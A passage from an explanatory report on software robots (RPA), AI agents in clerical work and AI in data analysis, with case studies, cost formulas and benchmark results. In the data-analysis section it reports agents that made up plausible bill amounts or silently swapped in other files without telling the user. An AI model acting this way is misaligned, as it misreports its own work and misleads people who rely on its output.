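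posts saved = cases per week × hours per case × share the robot finishes ÷ hours in a working week

With a 37.5-hour week and no exceptions, a task that takes a clerk four minutes would need about 1,700 cases a week to save three posts, while a 45-minute task would need only 150. "High volume" should therefore be measured in hours of work rather than number of cases. The formula overstates the savings, because exceptions tend to take longer than ordinary cases and somebody has to maintain the robot.

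Two steps from the invoice process give very different results:

| Condition | Matching the invoice with the order and delivery | Finding out why they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| High volume | Yes, every invoice needs it | Possibly, in a large office |
| Standardised | Yes, it compares the same three values | No, each cause can require different records |
| Rule-based | Yes, the tolerance settles it | Only for causes that someone has foreseen |
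| Stable | Yes, unless the systems change | No, new causes keep turning up |

Matching is suitable for a software robot as long as the three values are already in the system. Even in an office with thousands of disagreements a month, querying them is unsuitable, because it is hard to imagine anyone writing a rule in advance for a case like the missing invoice page in Suchman's study.

Some exceptions have recurring causes, however, and an office can give those to a robot. Lacity and colleagues studied a large European energy company where 25 to 30 people dealt with meter readings that the billing system had rejected, for example because the new reading was lower than the last one. The company had robots make the corrections that followed clear rules and left people the ones that needed judgement. It expected to need about 60% fewer staff for this work. RPA can therefore handle some exceptions,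 but the office has to divide the work into smaller steps first.

### Telefónica O2, 2004 to 2015

O2 is the best-documented early case, and it began with outsourcing. In 2004 the company moved much of its back-office work, the processing that customers don't see, to a contractor in Mumbai. By 2009 the contractor had 375 full-time posts on this work and O2 had 50 in Britain. Offshore work grew from about 400,000 to over a million transactions a month, and Indian wages rose. The contract was largely based on hourly pay, so the contractor had little reason to reduce the hours the work took.

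Wayne Butterfield, who was running O2's back office in 2010, wanted to halve the number of jobs there. O2 started by dropping some tasks altogether. Staff had been checking hundreds of thousands of orders to make sure they had gone out, although the order process was 99.99% accurate. Butterfield said the check might find one missing order, though at that level of accuracy it should have found about ten in every 100,000. O2 decided the check wasn't worth the effort. It also stopped checking whether staff had lifted a block on a customer's account after a change of SIM card, because software now lifted the block.

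O2 also simplified other processes and brought the contractor to Britain to learn more about the business. Lacity and colleagues report that these changes cut headcount by 10%, and they credit none of that cut to robots. If O2 had automated first, it might have paid for robots to do unnecessary checks.

The first robot trial, also in 2010, covered changing SIMs and adding a credit of a known amount to a customer's account. Blue Prism's consultants completed it within two weeks. The robots worked so fast that O2's fraud and security team searched for an intruder, and Butterfield, who had not told the IT department about the trial, nearly lost his job.

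O2's IT department already had a business process management system and doubted that the company needed anything else. Its team automated SIM changes and a similar process in three weeks, so the technical results were close. But O2 expected robots for ten processes to pay for themselves in ten months and make a net gain of nearly £1 million over three years, whereas it expected the management system to take up to three years to pay for itself and make no net gain.

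The management system needed developers, whereas back-office staff could build the robots. O2 counted transferring those staff as free because the back-office budget didn't change. This understates RPA's cost, because the staff came from a team that improved processes, and that kind of work had cut headcount by 10%.

O2 then offered its contractor a share of the savings if it would automate the work, but the contractor declined after six months. O2 instead sent two of its own staff on a week's training, and they were working almost independently about three months later. At first the robots were two to three times slower than people, partly because they ran on computers in Glasgow while O2's systems were in the south of England. O2 spent about 16 weeks correcting this. The computer that coordinated the robots worked well with 20 of them but failed when O2 had 80.

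By April 2015 O2 had automated 15 core processes, including SIM changes, credit checks and order processing, with a team of three developers. More than 160 robots handled 400,000 to 500,000 transactions a month, about 35% of all back-office transactions. Each robot was one software licence and handled around 3,000 transactions a month. Calls from customers asking what had happened to their requests fell by over 80%. The contractor had about 250 people on the remaining back-office work, and O2 would have needed nearly 500 people offshore without the robots.

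Blue Prism sponsored the research, and much of the account comes from Butterfield and Blue Prism's own staff. The transaction counts are probably reliable because the software logs them. The reported three-year return of 650% to 800% is more doubtful, since it depends on what O2 counted as a cost and how many people it would otherwise have employed. The later journal version, *Robotic Process Automation at Telefonica O2* (Lacity and Willcocks, 2016), gives annual returns of up to 200%, which is somewhat lower.

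*Robotic Process Automation at Xchanging* (Willcocks, Lacity and Craig, 2015) describes a smaller programme at a company that handles administration for the London insurance market. Xchanging also used software from Blue Prism, which sponsored this study too. By June 2015 the company had 27 robots and had automated 14 core processes. One robot, which staff named Poppy, creates the notes that insurance brokers use to submit premiums. Robots completed 93% of cases without a person, against a target of 80%. But a person has to put the broker's data into a standard template before Poppy can start, so clerks still do part of the work that makes the process suitable for a robot.

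### Two pilots that went no further

Wornow and colleagues interviewed managers who had led RPA projects and reported on two organisations that decided not to extend RPA after a pilot. One was the hospital with the unreliable robot, and the other was a large company that sells to businesses and wanted to automate invoice processing.

| | Invoice company | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up time | Over 12 months | About 18 months |
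| Set-up cost | $250,000 for the vendor and consultants, plus three staff | Tens of thousands of dollars |
| Accuracy | 60% at first, 95% after six more months | Not reported |
| Saving | Five people did the work of 20 | About a fifth of one post |
| Upkeep | Two full-time staff, plus batch reviews by an outside firm | The vendor monitored the robot, and managers still reviewed its output |

Most of these problems arose because the work did not meet the conditions for RPA. The hospital's robot handled only two narrow tasks for one insurer and one department, so it would have fallen far short of O2's three-post minimum. It also depended on websites that kept changing. The invoice company had plenty of invoices, but they varied by product, customer and contract date.

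The invoice company's robot saved far more labour than O2 required, but the company chose not to automate anything else this way. Processing one invoice wrongly could cost it tens of thousands of dollars, so a 5% error rate was expensive. So 95% accuracy is quite different from the 93% completion rate at Xchanging, where a person handled the remaining 7%. A robot can also complete a case wrongly, and people may not notice.

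These cases come from a paper that proposes AI as a replacement for RPA, so its authors had reason to choose disappointing projects, just as Blue Prism had reason to sponsor studies of successful ones. Neither group of cases can show how often RPA succeeds. They do suggest that a company should budget for continuing upkeep, which is easy to underestimate. At the European energy company, two people in a control room ran 300 robots that did the work of about 600 people, but the company's RPA teams had 15 to 21 members in total, including developers, managers and the teams in other departments.

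### Whether RPA frees clerks or replaces them

Advocates of RPA often say it frees clerks for more interesting work without eliminating their jobs. To test this claim, it helps to distinguish four things an employer can do when a robot takes over work.

| Employer's response | Who is affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided hiring | People who would have got the jobs | The energy company used robots instead of recruiting |
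| Reduced outsourcing | The contractor's staff | O2's contractor had fewer people on back-office work |
| Redeployment | Existing staff, who change jobs | Xchanging moved claims adjusters to work with customers |
| Dismissal | Existing staff, who lose their jobs | The three studies that Blue Prism sponsored report none |

O2's offshore figures combine avoided hiring with reduced outsourcing. The contractor's back-office posts fell by about 125, from 375 in 2009 to about 250 in 2015. The other 125 or so posts in the estimated saving are ones O2 would have needed as its business grew. This split is rough, and simplification may account for some of the fall. Lacity and colleagues mention that O2 redeployed some British staff, but they don't say what happened to the contractor's former back-office workers. Some may have moved to the contractor's other work for O2, such as answering customers'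 emails.

In the energy study, Lacity and colleagues state that they had seen no internal layoffs directly due to RPA, but the same company used robots to cut headcount at its contractors. It also brought 5% to 10% of its back-office volume back from India and gave that work to robots, which created no new jobs at home. They also mention that Wipro, a large Indian outsourcing company, expected automation to shrink its workforce by about 47,000 in three years, which shows where the industry thought jobs would be lost.

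Redeployment also limits how much an employer can save. If ten clerks move to other jobs in the same company, its wage bill stays the same, and the benefit is whatever they produce in their new jobs. To save wages without dismissing anyone, the company has to reduce outsourcing, grow without hiring or wait for people to leave. Xchanging relied partly on people leaving. If ten clerks leave an office each year, robots can replace only ten posts a year without dismissals. Paul Donaldson, who led RPA at Xchanging, expected this limit to become a problem once the company had automated enough work.

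Wornow and colleagues don't report what happened to the other 15 people at the invoice company. Some claims that RPA frees workers also come from research done before the robots were in use. For *Perceived Effects of Robotic Process Automation on Work Tasks and Processes*, Lukić Nikolić (2024) interviewed eight support staff at a Serbian IT company that was still planning its robots. Seven of them found their tasks meaningless, and most expected RPA to give them time for more customer requests. The interviews are good evidence that the staff wanted to be rid of the repetitive work, but they don't show what the company later did with any time saved.

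None of these studies has a comparison group, and studies of RPA and staffing that do have one appear to be very rare. O2's figure of nearly 500 is an estimate of what would have happened without robots, not a measurement from a similar company that had none. A better study would calculate

effect = change in staff at companies that adopt RPA − change in staff at similar companies that don't

over the same period. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It removes the effect of anything that changes staffing equally in both groups, such as a recession, but the result is misleading if the companies that adopt RPA were already growing or shrinking faster than the others.

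Tiedtke (2025), in *Automation, Firm size and Skill Groups*, applied the method to Portuguese companies that had imported automation technology. Small firms gained jobs after automating and larger firms lost them. The study looked at automation imports in general rather than RPA, and the jobs that benefited were mostly routine blue-collar ones, so the results may not apply to clerks. They are still a good reason not to assume that automation affects jobs the same way in every firm.

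On the available evidence, RPA clearly reduces the hours of clerical work needed per transaction. Employers have often made these reductions without dismissing their own staff, but the claim that nobody is displaced is much less well supported, because it usually leaves out contractors and people the company would otherwise have hired.

### How widely companies use RPA

Recent figures on the use of RPA are scarce, partly because official surveys tend to cover AI instead. The EU's survey includes RPA only when it is based on AI, and combines it with other software that automates workflows or assists decisions, according to notes by Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, reprinted by EU Reporter. The share of EU businesses using any kind of AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal, but these figures exclude businesses that use rule-based robots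 and no AI. In Japan, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Publication of the Results of the FY2025 Survey* (2026) covers RPA by name, but only in local government.

Ríos, Peña and Agnese (2025), in *The Rise of Robotic Process Automation in Chile*, surveyed 103 professionals, nearly all of them in Chile, in the second half of 2023. Of these, 66% said their companies had not started using RPA, 18% said their companies were still testing it with ten robots or fewer, and 16% said their companies had more than ten robots. In an earlier survey by the consultancy Deloitte, 16% of Chilean respondents had also implemented RPA, but there were only 25 of them.

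The true share of Chilean companies is probably much lower, because large companies employed 47% of Ríos and colleagues' respondents but make up only about 1% of the country's companies. A quarter of the respondents from large companies reported more than ten robots, compared with 7% of the other respondents. The researchers also advertised the questionnaire on LinkedIn, where people interested in RPA may have been more likely to answer it.

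In the same paper, Ríos and colleagues estimate that RPA could displace up to 75,000 workers in Chile, at a social cost of $1 billion. They did not use the survey answers for this projection, but assumed that 1% of employees in Chile work in purchasing and that robots would replace all of them. If only 0.5% worked in purchasing, the estimate would be half as large. Replacing every buyer is an extreme assumption, since buyers negotiate prices and choose suppliers as well as process orders. If robots instead took over 35% of buyers' work, the share of transactions they handled in O2's back office, they would do the work of about 26,000 full-time posts, and some of those posts would disappear through avoided hiring or redeployment rather than dismissal.

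## AI agents and work that varies from case to case

When a software robot's script has no rule for an invoice, the robot has to pass it to a clerk. An AI agent can often carry on, because it uses a language model to choose the next action based on what is on the screen or in the file. Agents therefore suit work that varies from case to case, such as reading suppliers' emails or finding a figure on an unfamiliar form. But they are slower than scripts, usually cost more per case, and may handle the same case differently the second time.

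### How an agent carries out a clerical task

An agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program, which Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, call the harness. The harness tells the model the goal and shows it the current screen or files, carries out the action that the model proposes, and reports the result. Suppose the supplier of the forty chairs emails its invoice as a PDF, and the agent's goal is to enter the invoice and match it with the order:

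1. The harness sends the model the goal, the office's rules and a picture of the screen, which shows the email.
2. The model proposes opening the attachment. The harness opens it and sends back a new picture.
3. The model reads the supplier's name, the order number and the total of €4,000, and proposes searching for the order in the accounting system.
4. The search finds nothing, because the supplier left a digit out of the order number. The model proposes searching by the supplier's name instead.
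5. The new search brings up an order for forty chairs. The model compares the amounts and proposes entering the invoice.
6. The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished, or that a clerk needs to take over.

A script could also search by the supplier's name, but only if someone had foreseen the missing digit and written a rule for it. The model also needs no new rule for an unfamiliar layout or for a sentence such as "please use our new address from March" in an email.

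Besides working through the screen, many agents can write short programs that read and change files directly. In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave the model Kimi K2.6 long tasks with documents, spreadsheets and presentations. It scored 14.4 out of 100 when it could only write code and 0.8 when it could only use the screen, where small mistakes add up over many clicks. On a different set of office tasks, which depend more on operating the programs, the screen-only version beat the code-only one by 68.9 to 55.6, and a combination of the two did best.

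The harness can matter as much as the model. In *StagedWorkspace*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) built a harness that lets a model both search the text of a set of files and open the originals. They tested it on OfficeQA Pro, a set of questions about US Treasury bulletins that counts only exact matches as correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 63.9% right in this harness, compared with a published score of 29.3% in another. Other conditions also differed, so the harness may not explain the whole gap. In more controlled tests, other models scored 8 to 12 percentage points higher with both kinds of access than with the weaker kind alone.

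### Why the same input can give different results

A language model calculates the probability of each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most probable text. Lowering the temperature makes the output more consistent, though not always identical.

An agent makes many such choices in a row, and each one changes what it has to deal with next. If it opens an invoice in the browser on one run and in a spreadsheet program on another, the two runs can go quite differently from there. Mistakes also accumulate. If each action succeeds with probability p and a task takes n actions, the chance that all of them succeed is

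chance of an error-free run = pⁿ

If an agent takes 20 actions that each succeed 97.5% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is only about 60%. Multiplying the success rates like this is too pessimistic for agents that notice and correct their mistakes, as in the search for the chair order. Different actions can also lead to the same result, since there is usually more than one way to find an order. Variation matters to an accounts office only if it changes the finished record.

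### Two direct comparisons with scripts

In *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025) compared an agent with scripts on three practice exercises for RPA developers. They built the scripts in UiPath, a widely used RPA program. The agent was Anthropic's tool for operating a computer, running Claude Sonnet 4.

| Exercise | Script | Agent | Time to build script | Time to instruct agent |
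|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy spreadsheet rows into a web form whose fields keep moving | 140 seconds, 10 of 10 runs succeeded | Failed its only run | 40 minutes | Not measured |
| Watch a share price and report when it falls below $70 | 54 seconds, 10 of 10 | 110 seconds, 9 of 10 | 38 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Copy details from four invoices into a file | 20 seconds, 10 of 10 | 203 seconds, 6 of 10 | 240 minutes | 15 minutes |

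The script was clearly faster. The difference in reliability is less certain, because even the gap between ten successes and six is not statistically significant with so few runs. One developer built each script once, so the building times are rough. The 240 minutes seem to include about an hour learning to use text-recognition software and another hour fixing a mistake.

On the form with moving fields, which should have suited the agent best, the agent found the right fields each time they moved, but its software froze before it could finish. The script completed all ten runs, so a script can handle layout changes if the developer has planned for them.

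On the invoices, the agent sometimes opened an office program it didn't need, and those runs usually failed. The harness sent the model only the three most recent screenshots, which may be one reason it had trouble keeping track of the task. Průcha and colleagues had already cut the exercise to a single page of invoices and replaced their short instructions with detailed ones. The exercises therefore tested the agent's ability to read and click more than its ability to plan.

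Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, compared a script with an AI agent on real work. A Brazilian breast specialist had been downloading her patients' mammography and ultrasound reports one by one from a laboratory's website. The researchers wrote a script to do this and built an agent for the same task using Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small and inexpensive model. Both processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart. For each examination listed on the website, they had to decide whether to download the report, leaving out duplicates, other kinds of examination and letters with similar names.

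| Measure, both rounds together | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| Wanted reports missed, out of 142 | 0 | 5 |
| Unwanted downloads, out of 314 possible | 5 | 11 |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The accuracy figures understate the difference between the script and the agent. Most of the listed examinations were unwanted, so a program that downloaded nothing would have made 69% of the decisions correctly. Unwanted documents made up 3.4% of the script's downloads and 7.4% of the agent's.

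The two programs also made different kinds of errors. The script sometimes picked the wrong part of a web page until the researchers found and corrected the cause. The agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, although the patients and instructions were the same and the model's temperature setting was low. Schulz and colleagues could not explain the change. They also give both programs a 100% rate for collecting every expected report, which is hard to reconcile with the five the agent missed.

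The study didn't test the agent's main advantage because the website's layout didn't change. Together, the two comparisons provide good evidence that scripts are faster and cheaper to run when the work is stable, but very little evidence about what happens when a supplier redesigns its invoices.

Both comparisons also used models well behind the current best. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, gave two versions of GPT-5.6 a set of 14 simulated office tasks, such as coding invoices, processing refunds and sorting bug reports. Each task had one item that the agent could not complete within the rules, and a forbidden tool that would have completed it. In the invoice task, one of five invoices had no contract. The agent was supposed to set it aside, but could have forced it through with a function reserved for the accounts payable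 manager. The agent followed the rules in all 840 runs. A typical run took 37 to 66 seconds, depending on the version and how much the model reasoned before acting.

This suggests that a strong model can be very consistent when its instructions state the rules. But the runs repeated the same 14 tasks with short queues of items, and the agent used purpose-built functions, which are easier than using a screen. Real offices also have unwritten rules, as O2 discovered when its robots shipped the duplicate iPhone orders.

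### When a script repays the cost of building it

Scripts cost more to build and agents cost more to run, so the better choice depends on the number of cases. The break-even point is

number of cases = extra cost of building the script ÷ saving per case

The following example is only an illustration, because it combines building times from Průcha and colleagues' invoice exercise with running costs from Schulz and colleagues' study of medical reports. The script took 225 minutes longer to build than the agent took to instruct. At $50 an hour for a developer, the extra time costs $187.50. Each report costs $0.187 with the agent and $0.030 with the script, so the script saves $0.157 per report and pays for itself after about 1,194 reports. The doctor's website had about 71 wanted reports per round, so she would need around 17 rounds of that size.

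Repairs can cancel the saving, because an hour of repair costs $50, as much as the script saves on about 318 reports. If changes to the website require an hour of repair more than once every 318 reports, the script never pays for itself.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Reports needed to break even |
|---|---|
| No change | 1,194 |
| The developer builds the script in one hour | 239 |
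| The agent's cost per report falls by half | 2,953 |
| Someone spends two minutes correcting each of the agent's extra errors | 655 |

An hour is about how long video tutorials take to build the same invoice script. The last row uses the 11 additional errors that Schulz and colleagues' agent made, or about one for every 13 wanted reports. It also assumes somebody notices the errors, and looking for them takes time too.

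For a small office with a few hundred varied invoices a year, an agent will often be cheaper than a script. At O2's volume of over 400,000 transactions a month, a script would soon pay for itself even if it saved only a few cents per case. Speed can also decide which to use. At 207 seconds per patient, one agent would need more than two days for 1,000 patients, while the script would finish in under five hours.

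### Combining agents and scripts

Offices can combine agents and scripts in at least three ways. In the first, the agent calls a script for the steps that follow fixed rules, as Schulz and colleagues' agent did. The model searched for patients and opened reports, while fixed code applied the date and keyword rules, saved each file and looked for duplicates. The researchers told the model not to extract reports by itself, because that was slow and used up much of its text allowance.

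In the second, the script handles ordinary cases and the agent handles the exceptions. Suppose the script runs on every report and fails on 7%, the share that Xchanging's robots passed to people. At Schulz and colleagues' prices, the average cost would be $0.030 + 0.07 × $0.187, or about $0.043 per report, less than a quarter of the cost of using the agent for everything. However, cases like the duplicate phone orders would not reach the agent, because the script doesn't detect them as failures.

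In the third, the model writes the script. Schulz and colleagues describe a 2024 project by Posedaru and colleagues in which a language model found the relevant parts of a web page and wrote code to extract the data. The code then ran without the model, so there was no AI charge for each case. Tests on three websites gave satisfactory results. Once a person has checked the code, it treats every case the same way, so any mistake they missed will affect every case.

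This third arrangement could change the break-even calculation most. If describing and testing the script took a person only 15 minutes longer than instructing an agent, the extra cost would be $12.50 and the script would pay for itself after about 80 reports. The savings from 27 reports would cover a repair that took a person five minutes. These times are assumptions, but current models are good at writing code, so the 240 minutes from 2025 is probably a poor guide to what a script costs now.

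### How well agents do longer office work

Retrieving a report takes a person a few minutes, but researchers have also tested agents on work that takes people hours or days. Scores from different tests are comparable only if the tests use the same definition of success. Some tests count the finished pieces of work that a customer would accept, while others count the share of requirements that each piece meets. An agent that gets the bank account wrong on an invoice but the other nine details right scores 90% by the second method.

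The Remote Labor Index uses the first method. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed on the website Upwork, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index. The median project took a person 11.5 hours, and the projects were worth more than $144,000 in total, or about $600 each on average. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

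When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from the Center for AI Safety, one of the index's makers, gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These scores date from July 2026 or earlier. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, is better at coding, reasoning and vision, so the best agents can probably complete more of the projects now.

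Some of the rise came from better harnesses. Fable 5's harness included a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models in that round. If it had spent the full amount every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the average project was worth. The actual cost may have been much lower, but a fair comparison with a freelancer has to include the cost of failed attempts.

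The index is also only a rough guide to office work. It includes data analysis, but many of its projects are in fields such as 3D modelling, architecture, video and audio. An agent that can't produce an acceptable animation might still process expense claims very well.

GDPval, from OpenAI, covers professional work more broadly. People grade the output here too, and Zhou and colleagues say the benchmark aims to test whether an agent's work is comparable in quality to a professional's. GDPval supplies the files needed for each task (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Workspace-Bench 1.0*), so it doesn't test whether the agent can find them in a crowded shared folder.

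*Workspace-Bench* does test this. It has 388 tasks for five jobs, including operations manager and logistics manager, spread over 20,476 files. An agent's score is the share of checklist items it meets. The best combination, the GLM-5.1 model in the DeepAgent harness, scored about 60%, and the average was 43.3%. People working with AI tools scored 80.7%. The agents had particular trouble understanding different types of file and working out which version of a file came from which.

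Zhou and colleagues' *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* has 100 tasks that practitioners proposed as suitable for a junior worker or intern. The tasks take people 2.3 hours on average. A program marks the finished files. A file scores zero if it fails any basic check, such as whether it opens. Otherwise, its score depends on how many requirements it meets, with deductions for damage such as unwanted changes.

| | Score out of 100 | Time per task | Cost per task |
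|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.8 | 2.3 hours | $6.86 |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.9 | 31 minutes | $1.48 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.5 | 12 minutes | $0.22 |

The low score for people shows how strict the marking is, especially as Zhou and colleagues used the best of at least two people's attempts at each task. The 18% scored by GLM-5.2, the best model they tested, is therefore better read as nearly two thirds of the human score than as 18% of the job. All five models came from Chinese companies, and the leading American ones might have done better.

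Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested stronger models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the standards Epoch would apply to an employee. Even so, Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given plenty of examples, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the graphic was hard to read.

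A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither new model met the employee standard either.

Epoch's tasks leave out work that AI already does well enough. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work.

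## Data analysis

Data analysis usually ends with a chart. Before that, someone has to settle the question, find figures that can answer it, correct mistakes in them, choose a method, do the calculation and work out what the result means. According to Bick and colleagues' survey, more than half of the American workers who analyse data for trends regularly use AI for it, but the survey doesn't show which of these steps the AI does or how well it does them.

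### The steps of an analysis

Data analysis is the use of recorded information to answer a question. Suppose the owner of ten shops wants to know whether sales are improving. An analyst might go through these steps:

| Step | What the analyst does |
|---|---|
| Frame the question | Decides that "improving" means higher average sales per shop than last year |
| Find the data | Gets both years' sales from the accounting system |
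| Clean the data | Removes duplicate entries and corrects a misplaced decimal point |
| Choose a method | Compares the two yearly averages |
| Compute | Adds up the sales and divides by the number of shops |
| Interpret | Works out whether the shops really did better or something else moved the average |
| Present | Draws a chart and writes a paragraph for the owner |

Analysts often return to earlier steps. An odd result can lead them to an error in the data, and learning which data exist can change the question they ask.

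Reporting differs from analysis because somebody has already settled the question, the data and the method. A monthly report of average sales per shop needs only new figures, so a script can often produce it. It requires analysis when the original definition doesn't cover a change in the business. If two of the ten shops close in March, someone has to decide whether to divide April's sales by ten or eight. Otherwise, the script will apply whatever rule its author happened to write.

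A decision depends on what the company wants as well as on the figures. An analysis might show that a shop loses €40,000 a year, but whether to close it also depends on the lease, the staff and how long the owner is willing to wait for an improvement. Many recommendations combine a finding, such as "this brand has the most room to grow", with advice about a decision, such as "spend the advertising budget on it".

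### Agents and people on the same tasks

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded people and AI agents doing the same 16 tasks. Four were data analysis tasks: building a predictive model, analysing share prices for a set of slides, comparing spending with a budget and checking several days of attendance records. The others covered engineering, administration, writing and design. For each task the researchers hired three freelancers with relevant experience, 48 people in all, and let them use any software they liked, including AI. The four agent set-ups were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source agent OpenHands with either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

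Freelancers and AI agents followed mostly the same steps in the same order but used different tools. The freelancers worked in programs such as Excel and PowerPoint. The agents wrote code in 94% of their runs, even for visual work such as designing a logo.

On tasks that both completed successfully, agents took 88.3% less time than people. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o (96.2% less) and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4 (90.4% less). However, the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's. The cost figures include failed attempts but not the time someone would need to identify them.

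Some of the failures were hard to spot. An agent that couldn't read scanned bills made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. Another couldn't extract the numbers from company reports the user had supplied, so it searched the web and worked from different files. Current models read printed documents much better, so they should invent data for this reason less often.

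About a quarter of the freelancers used AI themselves. Compared with those who worked without it, freelancers who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster, while those who handed it the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug its output. Wang and colleagues call handing over the whole task automation, but it was assisted work because a person still checked the output.

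These two percentages are based on very few people. If 24.5% of the 48 freelancers used AI, and three quarters of those used it as an aid, there were about nine people in the faster group and three in the slower one. They also chose for themselves how to use AI. Wang and colleagues point out that people with less expertise were more likely to hand everything over to AI, so the slower group might have been slower anyway. Checking AI's work may plausibly slow people down, but 17.7% is not a sound estimate of how much.

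### Finding and cleaning the data

In one demonstration by Wang and colleagues, the agent Manus failed a data-analysis task because it couldn't navigate the folders to reach the files it needed. When a person collected the files first, the agent produced a correct spreadsheet and did the analysis 68.7% faster than a person working alone.

*BI-Agent and BI-Bench* (2026) introduces a test of AI built from real business projects. It notes that existing tests focus mainly on the analysis step, and that language models can still struggle when they have to work through every stage.

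Finding the right information can be difficult even when it is all in one file. In *GDP.xlsx*, Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) tested models on 70 questions that professionals in 13 fields had written about complete workbooks and data files. One question was which tenancies belonged in a list. The model Muse Spark 1.3 missed three that qualified only because the tenant had a right to end the lease early. Those rights were on a separate sheet, and a filter hid one of the three. In another workbook, the label of an electrical cabinet appears only in a diagram pasted onto a sheet. People who use a file every day know where such details are, but the professionals rarely included that in their questions.

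The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of attempts, and the median score was 19.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model from the same company, scored 28 percentage points lower, so progress has been fast. An answer passes only if it meets all of the roughly 11 criteria for its question. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each criterion would pass only about 40% of the time, so a model with a low pass rate may still get most of each answer right. The professionals also started from work at which AI had already failed them, so the scores don't measure how often models fail on ordinary spreadsheet questions.

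Still, the strict marking suits this kind of question, because a list with seven of the ten tenancies looks as complete as the full list. The property company would find out about the other three when it received the wrong rent.

Data cleaning is easier to automate when the rule is clear. Code can remove exact duplicates from 10,000 rows faster than a person and with fewer mistakes. Deciding whether "J. Smith Ltd" and "John Smith Limited" are the same customer needs interpretation, and so does finding an error that nobody has described. On the 321 business spreadsheet tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), current models and spreadsheet products had an overall accuracy below 35%, and their accuracy was substantially lower on tasks that involved finding and correcting errors. For now, AI is best used to help find and clean data, with a person checking its work for omissions as well as errors.

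### Choosing a method and calculating

Calculation needs people least of all the steps in data analysis, because AI agents write the code and ordinary software does the arithmetic. Most remaining errors come from setting up the wrong calculation.

*MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on building 101 financial workbooks from scratch. The authors estimate that the longest would take an experienced person 33 hours. To pass a task, an agent has to answer every question about the results correctly and meet nearly all of more than 100 standards for a clear workbook, such as stating units. The best agent passed 16% of the tasks. Numerical accuracy alone was below 60% on tasks of medium difficulty or harder.

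Most of the numerical errors came from misread instructions or poor professional judgement. For example, one agent paid staff their full monthly salary twice a month. Another compared a gross profit that included other operating income with a budget figure that excluded it, so the difference was not a useful measure of whether the company had met its budget, even though the subtraction was presumably correct.

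One task requires a daily model of a company's finances over 3,653 days. A cost of $100 a day, for example, comes to $3,100 in January and $2,800 in February. Dividing the yearly cost of $36,500 by 12 instead gives $3,041.67 for both months. The yearly total is still right, so anyone who checks only that total will miss the mistake.

Scores with partial credit look much better. On *MBABench* (2026), an earlier benchmark of the same kind, the top agents scored 92.4 out of 100 on easier tasks and 72.6 on harder ones. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

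Workbooks need to be clear because other people have to use them. Poeltl and colleagues mention that an unclear spreadsheet led Barclays to buy 179 more assets than it intended from the failed bank Lehman Brothers in 2008. Agents often built workbooks that were hard to change or check, for instance by fixing the timeline to one period or deeply nesting formulas.

### A correct answer to the wrong question

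Return to the owner of the ten shops. Last year they sold €500,000 each on average. This year, a colleague removes two loss-making shops from the file because they are about to close, and an AI calculates correctly that the other eight sold €550,000 each. Suppose the two missing shops sold €300,000 each last year and €200,000 each this year. There are now three possible comparisons:

| Comparison | Last year | This year | Change |
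|---|---|---|---|
| Ten shops last year, eight this year | €500,000 | €550,000 | 10% higher |
| All ten shops in both years | €500,000 | €480,000 | 4% lower |
| The same eight shops in both years | €550,000 | €550,000 | None |

The arithmetic is right in every row, but the 10% rise comes entirely from leaving out the weakest shops in one year and not the other. Average sales for the business as a whole fell by 4%, and the shops that will stay open are not growing.

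This mistake is hard to assign to a single step. Removing the shops looks like a cleaning error, but it would have been correct for a question about the remaining eight if the colleague had removed them from both years. Repeating the calculation won't reveal the mistake, and neither will a stronger model given only this year's file and last year's average, so someone has to ask which shops are in the file.

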